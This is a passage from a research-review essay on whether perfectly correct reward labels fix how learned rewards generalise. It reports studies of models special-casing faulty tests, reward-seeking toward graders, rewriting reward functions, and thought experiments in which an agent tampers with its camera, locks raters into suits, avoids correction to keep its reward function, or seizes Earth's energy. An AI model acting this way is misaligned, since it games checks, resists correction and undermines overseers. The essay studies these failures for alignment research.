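To test whether more data would remove the difference, they trained reward models from a small Gemma and a small Llama, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed the same. With another dataset, reducing the gap took about 100,000 comparisons or more. Even that many didn't close the gap between either of these models and one from a third family, Qwen. The gap was also large between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, though the training method they used is designed to preserve more of the original language model.

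One-word answers are a narrow test, and neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is obviously wrong. The preference data came from ordinary sources, not omniscient raters, and may have contained few comparisons relevant to this choice. That makes the result a good example of underdetermination, however, because where the labels didn't determine which answer was better, each reward model kept some of its initial preference.

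Developers can also choose the starting point. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding artificial documents about misbehaving AIs made the models misbehave noticeably more, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

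*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) comes closest to testing how a model chooses between goals that fit its training data equally well. The researchers trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about a set of principles called the Charter. They then fine-tuned it on examples in which following the Charter and maximising profit always led to the same action. These examples couldn't show the model which motive was right, but the earlier documents influenced how it generalised from them. However, a small amount of conflicting fine-tuning data undermined this effect.

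That fragility would be less of a problem with omniscient raters, who would never supply an example that rewarded the wrong motive. It might even help them, because if a little conflicting data can undo a good starting point, a little correct data might also undo a bad one, provided it includes cases where the two motives lead to different actions.

Pretraining can matter even when the rewards contain no information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) examines how language models sometimes improve after training on random rewards. It compares two versions of a model, one pretrained mostly on a broad collection of web text and the other also on a curated mixture of high-quality and task-focused data. Both were then trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. The second improved more on average, and its results also varied more. Since the answers and rewards were identical,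 the difference must have come from the models themselves.

### Twenty-five reward models from the same data

Chance can also make models differ. Computers generate the "random" numbers used in training from a starting number called a seed, and changing the seed changes things like the network's initial parameters and the order of its examples. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much changing the seed affects reward models.

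Researchers pretrained five copies of the language model T5, changing only the seed. The seed determined each copy's initial parameters and which part of a large text collection it saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, using different seeds, to get 25 reward models. They repeated this for three model sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering users helpfully, and writing news summaries faithful to the article.

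The 25 models did about equally well on new examples of the kind they had trained on. At the largest size, they agreed with the human preference between two Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. This score would have given a developer little reason to choose one model over another.

The differences appeared when the reward models had to choose the best of several new summaries written by a language model. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models picked the same summary.

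| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | Picking at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

With 16 summaries, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which was best more often than they agreed. This alone needn't be serious, because the best few of 64 summaries may be almost equally good. The rewards are more informative. Reward models gave their top choices out of 64 summaries an average reward of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Reward models from other pretraining runs gave the same top choices 2.35. So about three-quarters of the apparent improvement remained when another model scored the summaries, and about a quarter appeared only in the scores of the model that chose them.

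As Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy with reinforcement learning on one reward model's scores, the reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank its summaries, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak.

The labels contained errors. People often disagree about which summary is better, and the reward models may differ partly because they fit that noise in different ways. But all 25 were trained on the same preference data, so differences in the labels can't explain why they diverged. Correct labels would presumably reduce the variation without eliminating it, since they would still provide no direct information about the new summaries.

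If the models' errors were independent, averaging several models would cancel many of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging helps when reward models are used to choose the best of 64 summaries. The chosen summary beat the original policy's 90% of the time with an average of five reward models that had different pretraining seeds, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining seed, and 85.3% with a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the summaries, so it may share some of the smaller models' mistakes.

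But all the reward models shared some errors. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the average of five reward models, about half of the policy's answers were lists. On the Reddit task, summaries became twice as long. When the goal was faithfulness to a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid saying anything false. Averaging didn't help with these errors because all the reward models generalised in the same wrong direction. Their agreement far from the training data was therefore no sign that they were right, which is a problem for the optimists' cautious judge.

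Later work confirms that chance matters, though how much depends on what is measured. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with the same data and settings, and the models gave widely different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. Some of this spread may be harmless, because the Bradley–Terry formula leaves the zero level for each prompt arbitrary. Eisenstein and colleagues had dealt with this by adding a small penalty that pulled the two rewards in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

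*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) separates the effect of the seed from that of small, unpredictable differences in how hardware carries out calculations. In one category of a standard test for reward models, the variation was 0.072 across five seeds but only 0.008 across five runs with the same seed. Most of the variation in this category therefore came from what the seed controls, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data.

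### Chance and starting point in the policy

Reinforcement learning adds another source of chance, because the policy writes the answers that the reward model or rater will score. Even an omniscient rater can't correct behaviour that the policy never happens to try in training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated its experiments with three random seeds. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a model learns from its own sampled answers, added randomness to the results. The paper suggests that one reason is that a model can write different answers with different seeds, and so receive different rewards, even when the training examples are the same. DPO, which trains a model directly on a fixed set of comparisons, was generally less sensitive to the seed.

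The policy's starting point also affects how much it can learn from a correct reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the speed of learning depends strongly on how much rewards vary among the answers the policy tends to write. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem ten times and gets it wrong each time. A perfectly accurate grader gives every attempt zero, so training can't favour one attempt over another. The model may learn more from a less accurate grader that gives points for promising steps. In some of the paper's experiments, a limited amount of training with a learned reward model improved the policy more than the same amount with the true reward, and the best reward model depended on the language model being trained. A weak model could therefore learn little from an omniscient rater who only said "right" or "wrong".

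### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

In 2025, researchers tried to teach GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to cheat by training it only on examples in which it hadn't cheated. They gave it programming exercises that came with test cases, one of which was wrong. The only way to pass every test was to special-case, which means writing code that recognises the input in the faulty test and returns that test's wrong answer.

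The researchers first told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, and said that it wouldn't be rewarded otherwise. With this instruction, it special-cased 28% of the time. They sampled ten solutions to each exercise, selected for honest ones, and used a language model to filter out remaining cheats. They then read many of the solutions themselves and removed two or three cheats that the filter had missed, which left 146 examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these without the instruction that had encouraged it to cheat.

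The resulting model special-cased significantly more often than the original on new exercises of the same kind. When the instruction stayed in the training examples, special-casing fell, as one would expect from training on honest solutions. With the instruction left out, the model trained on honest solutions cheated nearly as much as one trained entirely on cheating solutions with the instruction left in. One commenter pointed out that this comparison is less dramatic than it sounds, because a model trained to cheat on instruction is less likely to cheat without it.

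The likely explanation is the reasoning the model wrote before each solution, which was also part of the training data. In half of the examples it mentioned the test cases, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it identified a test case as wrong. In one exercise, the task was to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, and one test wrongly gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to get around this, decided to write the correct logic first, and submitted an honest function. Training on this example reinforces the honest function, but it also teaches the model to think about getting around tests when nobody has asked it to.

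Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from text written by a closely related model, even when the text seems unrelated to them. The researchers checked this by training other OpenAI models on the same 146 examples. Special-casing rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before this training. In every case, however, it was higher than after training on the same examples with the instruction left in. The effect therefore can't be purely subliminal, though subliminal learning may have contributed to the rise in GPT-4o-mini.

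A commenter suggested that the filtering might be responsible. Exercises that are hard to cheat on would pass the filter more often, including those where the model talked about cheating but found no good way to do it. Taking the best of ten attempts should have reduced this problem, since it kept some exercises on which the model usually cheated. Nobody had yet tried the most informative test, training on the solutions without the reasoning.

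The researchers found the effect only in this task and in a multiple-choice version of it, where the model had to choose between an honest solution and a special-cased one. They don't think it explains why leading models cheat on tests today. The model learned by imitating selected examples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning, so this also isn't a case of a learned reward generalising badly.

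The experiment is still relevant to omniscient raters, because the filter did the job of a rater who judges only the final code and is never wrong about it. The new exercises were of the same kind as the old ones, so the problem wasn't a shortage of unfamiliar cases in training. The approved code was correct, but the examples also contained reasoning, and a rater who judged that too might have rejected some of them. It remains open whether correct rewards would have the same effect in reinforcement learning. This result depended on leaving out the instruction, whereas in reinforcement learning a model usually trains under the same prompt that produced its answers.

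Other researchers have changed the prompt for the opposite purpose, which they call inoculation. If the training examples show a trait that the developers don't want, they add an instruction asking for that trait. The model then needs to change less to produce the examples, and it shows less of the trait when the instruction is absent. In a small test in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the training favoured answers that were both playful and brief. After training with an instruction to be brief, the model became almost as playful as with a neutral instruction, but it picked up almost none of the brevity. The effect was harder to control in other cases, and some instructions changed traits in the wrong direction.

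A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), gives a reason not to rely on this too heavily. Earlier research had found that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in general. When the training included an instruction telling the model it was a malicious, evil assistant, the model showed almost none of this malice by default afterwards. But telling the model it was evil easily brought the malice back, and even an instruction to write secure code did so to some degree. The model had still learned the trait, and the training instruction had mainly affected when the model showed it.

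### Changing how a reward generalises without changing the labels

If labels don't settle how a reward generalises, developers could try to influence its generalisation directly. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) does this for robots that learn a reward from human demonstrations. In the paper's main example, someone shows a robot how to pack a bag for an art class by putting in a paintbrush. The robot might learn a reward for packing paintbrushes, which wouldn't help when the next class needs modelling clay.

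Their method changes which new situations count as similar to the old ones, without changing the learned reward. The language model GPT-4o compares the person's demonstrations with movements the person didn't choose, and describes the apparent intent in words, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot meets a new object, GPT-4o classifies it as relevant or irrelevant to that intent. If the object is relevant, the robot treats it as the corresponding object from training, so modelling clay gets the reward learned for a paintbrush. Otherwise, the robot treats it as a distraction.

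Amin and colleagues compared GIFT with judging similarity by appearance, by the wording of descriptions, and by asking GPT-4o to match objects without first working out the intent. Judging by appearance treated a scrubbing brush as similar to a paintbrush, and judging by wording treated a toothbrush as similar to one. They tested the methods in simulation on four tasks with more than 50 objects, and measured how often the reward was higher for whichever of two movements the person would prefer. GIFT did best on all four tasks. It improved on the next best method by 7% in the two simpler tasks, such as carrying a mug without taking liquid near electronics, and by 20% in the two harder ones, packing a bag and putting things away in a drawer. On a real robot arm, it correctly treated modelling clay as an art supply and a phone as a valuable object.

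All the methods were given the same simulated demonstrations, which came from a known reward function, so mistakes by the demonstrator can't explain why the other methods did worse. GPT-4o did better with an inferred intent than without one, which suggests that the improvement didn't come only from adding a capable language model. For these everyday objects, GPT-4o's knowledge of what people usually want was a better guide than visual or verbal resemblance.

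The inferred intent can still be wrong. A demonstration with a paintbrush fits "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies" equally well, but only the first includes modelling clay. Amin and colleagues list as limitations that GPT-4o may describe an intent too broadly or too narrowly, and that their method has no way to indicate uncertainty. They suggest that a future version could ask the user.

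## The rater's judgement and the recorded rating

Developers can separate many rival goals by adding a training example on which they differ. For the robot that packs art supplies, a demonstration with modelling clay would do this. It is much harder to separate "happy humans" from "ratings indicating happy humans", because every verdict reaches the training system as a recorded rating. Even an omniscient rater's verdict has to pass through a keyboard, a network and a database, and a system could learn to pursue the recorded number.

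### A magic box and a camera

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an ideal agent that has to work out its goal from what it observes, and conclude that it can never separate the message from what the message is about. Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a thought experiment in an article for The Decoder. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the display, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records. The box is never wrong, so it stands in for an omniscient rater.

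The agent has to learn how its actions affect its reward. It will notice that past rewards always matched both the number on the display and the number the camera recorded. It could therefore predict reward from the display (the display model) or from what the camera records (the camera model). Both models fit all the past data as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

But the two models make different predictions if the agent holds a sheet of paper in front of the camera. Suppose the box displays 0.6 and the paper has a 1 written on it. The display model predicts a reward of 0.6, and the camera model predicts 1. The agent gets 1, because its reward depends on the number the camera records. This contradicts the display model, so the agent rejects that model.

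The number on the display reaches the agent only through the camera, so no experiment can favour the display model over the camera model. Developers could try to add another route by demonstrating the paper trick in training and pressing a button that means "this is not your real reward". In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen points out that this training would also fit a slightly longer camera model, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button.

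In this sense, as Cohen and colleagues put it, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, and "no observation can refute that". An agent that interfered with the wire behind the camera might refute the camera model, but only in favour of a model about the wire. Such experiments shift the agent's best explanation to a later step in the process that delivers the reward, never back towards the state of the world.

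Once the agent accepts the camera model, its best plan is to make sure the camera sees a 1 forever. Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would never finish this task, because it could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people. It would therefore compete with humans for all the usable energy on Earth.

However, the paper experiment only shows the agent which rewards it will receive. An agent that wanted the world to be good could do the same experiment, get a reward of 1, and conclude that its camera was no longer reading the box. The result changes what the agent pursues only if the agent chooses actions by the reward it expects from them. Much of the disagreement about this argument is over whether trained systems choose actions this way.

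### Six assumptions

Cohen sets out six assumptions in the interview and discusses how several of them could fail.

| Assumption about the agent | A case in which it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do | It does one narrow task and can rely on fixed habits |
| It plans rationally and tests its hypotheses when that is worthwhile | Developers deliberately design it to plan differently |
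| It doesn't start out thinking the display model far more plausible than the camera model | It only plays chess |
| Experiments cost it little | It cares only about its next few rewards |
| Its possible actions include some way of taking over the world | It can only show text to a person in a sealed room |
| It can beat a less capable opponent whenever winning is possible | It is barely more capable than the people opposing it |

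The third assumption seems the most doubtful. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler model than one that includes the Earth, a computer on it and a way of interfering with that computer, so the program would never test the second model. Cohen thinks this protection disappears when an agent's work requires a detailed understanding of computers and cameras anyway, because the camera model then takes little extra effort to represent. Even then, the agent might not consider the camera model about as plausible as the display model. That depends on the agent's built-in preferences among models, and we have seen how hard it is to say which of two such goals is simpler. Cohen also thinks developers might be able to make the camera model so complicated, with devices like the button, that an agent would ignore it, and would like researchers to investigate this.

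Developers have more control over the fourth and fifth assumptions. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, propose an agent that works in a sealed room with the person who rewards it and cares only about the reward for the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so by the time the agent can affect the outside world, it has already received all the reward it cares about and has no use for power there. Cohen accepts in the interview that this agent might still manipulate the person in the room, which would be bad but not a disaster.

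The fifth assumption also limits which agents the argument covers. If an agent tampers with its reward, people will switch it off unless it can stop them, and it will get less reward in the long run. Cohen therefore doubts that the argument works for agents too weak to take over. Such an agent might behave well for years and give its developers no warning.

### What an omniscient rater can mark down

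The argument already assumes that the box is always right, so replacing it with an omniscient rater doesn't answer the argument. But developers could make tampering part of training and have the rater mark it down. Tyre suggested something like this in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, replying to Wentworth's example of an AI that locks its raters into mechanical suits that make their fingers press the thumbs-up button. Tyre said developers would simulate such scenarios and penalise them heavily, so an AI that went on to do exactly that would mean the training hadn't worked at all.

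Wentworth's answer supposes that the AI has a detailed model of its own training, including the simulation. When it gets a chance to put simulated raters in the suits, it predicts that the actual people who produce its ratings will rate this badly, so it refrains. Training reinforces that reasoning. Later, outside the simulation, it gets a chance to put those people in the suits. It predicts that its ratings will then be excellent, so it puts them in.

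In both cases, the AI's goal is to get high ratings from the real raters. Wentworth notes that it doesn't need to deceive anyone or plan ahead for its release. It could care only about the current episode, provided it knows where its ratings come from.

An omniscient rater would rate every simulated case correctly, but the ratings in this story were already correct. To separate the two goals, training would have to include a case in which the AI successfully tampers with its real ratings. In that case the database records a high rating whatever the rater thinks, so training rewards the tampering. If the attempt fails, the database records the rater's low rating, but an AI that wants high ratings would also avoid attempts that fail. One correct label on a distinguishing case would rule out most of the rival goals covered by the lemma of Friedl and colleagues. The recorded rating is unusually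 hard to rule out because the correct label isn't recorded in the cases that distinguish it from the intended goal.

Developers might notice the tampering later and correct the entry before training on it. That would teach the AI that this kind of tampering doesn't raise the rating used in training, but the goal "get a high rating that nobody corrects" would still fit the training data.

Omniscience does rule out one version of the problem. Wentworth gave three examples of what an AI's concept of the rating process might be. It might be the verdict of a hypothetical person who looks at a few snapshots of the world, in which case the AI would perfect whatever appears in the snapshots and do anything it liked with the rest of the universe. It might be the actual raters, who would end up in the suits. Or it might be the place in the software that stores each press, which the AI would fill with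 thumbs-up. An omniscient rater doesn't judge by snapshots, so correct ratings would be evidence against the first concept whenever the snapshots were misleading, but not against the other two.

Tyre was also hopeful because an AI that understands its situation has an incentive to keep its existing values. If it had learned early to care about people, it might protect that concern during the rest of its training. Tyre admitted that this led to a bizarre scenario in which the AI eventually hacks its ratings while taking care not to hurt anyone. But the idea that an AI would protect its early values also appears in the main objection to Cohen's argument.

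### Turner's objection

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argues that very capable trained systems generally won't be reward optimisers, although many people expected them to be. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

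Suppose a person rewards an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Eventually the AI learns what the button does and could press it itself, but training has never strengthened any thoughts about pressing buttons, so Turner asks why it would. The AI may even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would make it care about buttons, and less rubbish would then end up in the bin. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason. They know that a drug would be rewarding, but they care about other things that the addiction would displace.

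Turner argues that training selects for wanting reward no more strongly than for wanting anything else that always accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red one, training selects equally for wanting reward, wanting to reach the object and wanting to reach red things. This is Turner's answer to the argument that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it.

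This is an argument against reward as the likely target, but it doesn't show that the target will be the intended one, since "reach red things" is also a mistake. If Turner is right, the recorded rating is only one of many unintended targets that omniscient raters would not rule out, and not an especially likely one.

Cohen replies in the interview that the word "reward" causes confusion. An agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games doesn't know at the start of each game what counts as success, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It can then interfere with that observation. If someone says that an agent "just wants to win at chess", Cohen would say the agent is convinced that reward comes only from winning at chess. Cohen thinks the third assumption fails in this case, and that this requires an enormous built-in bias towards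 the display model.

Cohen also finds it hard to believe that a system could get far more reward than any person without trying to. This reply is much weaker if the raters are omniscient, because an AI that only wants people to be happy can then get as much reward as an AI that wants reward, unless the latter tampers. As long as no tampering succeeds in training, training does not favour the AI that wants reward.

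The two also disagree about evolution. Turner, like Yudkowsky, cites it as proof that selecting for something, in this case passing on genes, needn't produce an agent that wants it. Cohen regards evolution as a slow and clumsy optimiser that can learn only from what actually happens. Evolution hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks, but a training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate them in advance and adjust the agent to use them. By the same reasoning, the algorithm could train the agent on simulated opportunities to tamper.

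Cohen and Turner are partly talking about different systems. Cohen's agent uses a model of the world to plan for reward. Turner added a note in 2023 restricting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without such a model. Turner accepts that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that plans for reward using Solomonoff's prior, would seize control of its reward, but doesn't think real systems are becoming more like AIXI. The question post *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern argued against Turner that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward.

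Turner has since withdrawn one argument from the 2022 essay. It assumed that an agent would have no concept of reward early in training, so training couldn't reinforce thoughts about reward. But language models are trained on text about reward before RLHF starts, and Turner now says RLHF may well reinforce such thoughts.

### Do current models seek reward?

By 2025, language models were often cheating on programming tasks, for example by writing the expected test answers into their code. Many people took this as evidence against Turner. In a follow-up essay on TurnTrout, Turner distinguishes completing a task in an unintended way, as these models did, from trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000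 trials.

Turner admits that this tests only tampering. A model might choose every action to get reward without ever touching the reward function, and nobody knows a reliable way to distinguish that motive from others that lead to the same behaviour. Even a model that writes that it wants a higher reward may just mean that it wants to do well.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* takes an intermediate position. The commenter thinks that in certain kinds of coding work, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wants to "solve the task", where "the task" is closer to what gets rewarded than to what people intend. The commenter doesn't think o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could, but expects that stronger versions of this tendency to "solve the task" could be dangerous for similar reasons.

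Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, tested motives more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy read that the grader, the system that scores its work, rewards a compact way of writing Python lists while the model's developers prefer ordinary loops. The other read the reverse. If the first copy then uses the compact style 80% of the time and the second 30% (made-up figures), the grader gap is 50 percentage points, which means the model tends to choose the style it believes the grader rewards over the one it believes its developers prefer.

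The researchers measured this gap at several stages of an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, and found that it tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The gap stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developers. In tests of honesty, a late version's willingness to break a promise in order to finish a task depended much more than an early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded. In another example, a late version that was supposed to give a random odd number answered 4 when a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers.

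As a check, they applied the method to a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

These results don't meet Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. The models did what they thought a grader would reward, but they didn't interfere with the reward, and the test can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some other purpose. Turner would accept being proved wrong by a system that, after ordinary reinforcement learning, chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time and tries to influence the reward signal itself. But the results make it harder to believe that training rarely reinforces thoughts about reward.

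Their implications for omniscient raters are less clear. The graders in the o3 run were presumably imperfect, so modelling their preferences would sometimes have earned more reward, and nobody has done the same experiment with perfect graders. Højmark and colleagues say that even with a perfect grader, a reward-seeking model could misgeneralise where nobody is grading it or where grading no longer has any influence. They add that penalising bad behaviour may just teach such a model more about what the grader rewards.

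### Judging plans by the current reward function

If the danger comes from agents that plan for future reward, developers could change what those agents count as reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses one such proposal, which it traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber. A standard agent adds up the rewards it expects to receive, including any that come from a reward function it has altered. The proposed agent instead predicts future states of the world and scores them with its current reward function.

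Suppose an agent can bring two diamonds to a goal area for a reward of 2, or rewrite its reward function to give it 100 for doing nothing. A standard agent compares the rewards it would receive, 2 and 100, and rewrites the function. An agent modified to score both plans with its current reward function, under which doing nothing is worth 0, brings the diamonds to the goal area.

When people want to change the function themselves, the agent's response depends on how it plans. In one of the paper's examples, the agent moves around a grid of rocks and diamonds. Its reward function wrongly favours rocks at first, but a user will correct it if the agent passes by. If the agent takes into account that a new function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to preserve the old one, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if it would always follow its current function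 has no reason to avoid the user or seek them out. In the example, it passes the user, gets the correction and collects diamonds.

The choice matters even with an omniscient rater, because an agent that protected its reward function could keep an early version learned from a few hundred correct ratings and prevent the rater from improving it with further ratings.

If its assumptions hold, the proposal gives the agent no reason to tamper with the reward function or the ratings that train it, for example by filling the database or putting the raters in suits. One assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect the function, for instance, the agent might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate.

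But the agent can still tamper with the reward function's input. In a second version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and the unchanged reward function counts them as diamonds. The sheet of paper in front of the magic box works the same way. Neither would fool an omniscient rater, but a reward model that scores camera images might score them wrongly, because it doesn't have the rater's knowledge.

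Everitt and colleagues discuss another fix, which makes the reward depend on what the agent believes about the world and not directly on the image. An agent that has taped a picture to its own lens still believes that there is no diamond there, so it gains nothing. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which is close to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. An omniscient rater could say what any belief state meant, but the reward function would still have to interpret the states nobody had labelled. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent optimises the reward function its designers give it, so they do not address the possibility that training produces a policy with some other goal.

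## What happens when a reward model trained on correct labels is optimised

An agent that never tampers with anything still optimises a learned reward, which may be wrong about cases no rater has judged. Researchers can study how much this matters by simulating an omniscient rater. They choose a reward function, stipulate that it defines what is good, and use it to label pairs of behaviours. They then train a reward model on those labels, train a policy against the reward model, and score the policy with the original function. The labels are correct by definition, so if the policy scores badly, the cause must be in the learning or the optimisation.

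These experiments don't cover cases where the recorded rating differs from the one the rater gave, because every label reaches the training system intact and the policy cannot change it.

### Three robots and a rater who was always right

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) ran this test with three simulated robots. One had to reach a target with the tip of its arm, another had to feed a person with a spoon, and the third had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. To get behaviour of varying quality, the researchers took a policy that did the task well and made it act at random some of the time. They used the true reward function to choose the better run in each pair, and trained a small neural network to learn a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons. They then trained one policy on the learned reward for a million steps,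 and another on the true reward.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one, so a failure of reinforcement learning to optimise that reward does not explain the bad behaviour. In the reaching task, the bad policy scored 45.0 and the good one 3.4.

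The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. Its true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the network also received the speed of each joint as an input. High speed was correlated with slightly higher reward in the training runs, so the network learned a small bonus for speed. The bonus did little harm at ordinary speeds, but the policy reached speeds far beyond any in the training data, where the bonus outweighed everything else. Performance improved greatly when the researchers removed the irrelevant inputs.

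That remedy didn't help the feeding robot, because its mistake involved an input that did matter. Nearly all the training runs approached the mouth from the front, and the spoon went too far in very few of them, so getting closer to the mouth almost always meant moving further back. The network learned to reward moving back, and the robot carried the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it.

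Scratching was the hardest to fix. It still failed after the researchers had supplied more data, a larger network, perfect labels and every relevant input, and had removed the irrelevant ones. A scratch succeeds only if the robot touches the arm some distance from its last point of contact and doesn't press too hard. The network had all the information needed to learn to detect this, but didn't. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched.

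An omniscient rater is little use to a reward model that can't observe what the rater's judgements depend on. In another version of the feeding task, the comparisons took account of whether food stayed on the spoon, but the reward model had no information about the food. The policy trained with this reward model brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model could observe the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food.

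Correct labels did help, since the policies got much worse when Tien and colleagues added various kinds of rater error. The reward models' accuracy on new comparisons hardly showed this decline, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed it. For two kinds of error, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels.

The network also probably saw only 324 runs, compared in every combination. That many runs form exactly 52,326 pairs, the number of training comparisons, just as 60 runs form the 1,770 pairs in the test set. Once a rater has ranked those 324 runs perfectly, further comparisons between them add no information about spinning at high speed if no robot did it in any of them.

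In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) later tried to choose the comparisons better, testing their method in simple grid worlds with planted misleading clues. In one task, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. If the agent always walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water is a reliable sign of success, and a reward model may learn to reward still water anywhere. Their method picks the run that should most reduce the reward model's uncertainty, and the rater places it in a ranking of all the runs so far. In a lava-crossing task, this raised the average true return from 8.7 to 17.7, mainly because fewer reward models learned the planted clue. The statistical evidence is fairly weak, however, because each experiment had only five repetitions.

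### A large reward model in place of the rater

Nobody can write down a true reward function for answers to arbitrary questions, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters as the rater. The scores of this "gold" model defined the quality of an answer, and when comparing answers it always picked the one it scored higher. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.

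The researchers optimised against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. They measured how far each method had moved from the original language model by the KL divergence, which is zero if every answer is as likely as before and grows as the answers become less typical of the original model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

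If d is the square root of this divergence, these formulas fit the gold scores well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the improvement in the gold score, α measures how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and β measures how quickly the benefit disappears. Each optimisation method has its own α and β. As a made-up example, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The improvement reaches its maximum of 1 at d = 2 and falls back to zero at d = 4. If β were half as large, the maximum would be 2, at d = 4. The proxy's score meanwhile keeps rising, so it doesn't show when to stop optimising.

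Gao and colleagues found the best-of-n formula in experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. β fell smoothly as the proxies got larger. More labels helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely did better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times did not improve it. The usual penalty on KL divergence from the original model had about the same effect as stopping training earlier.

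Researchers call this overoptimisation and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

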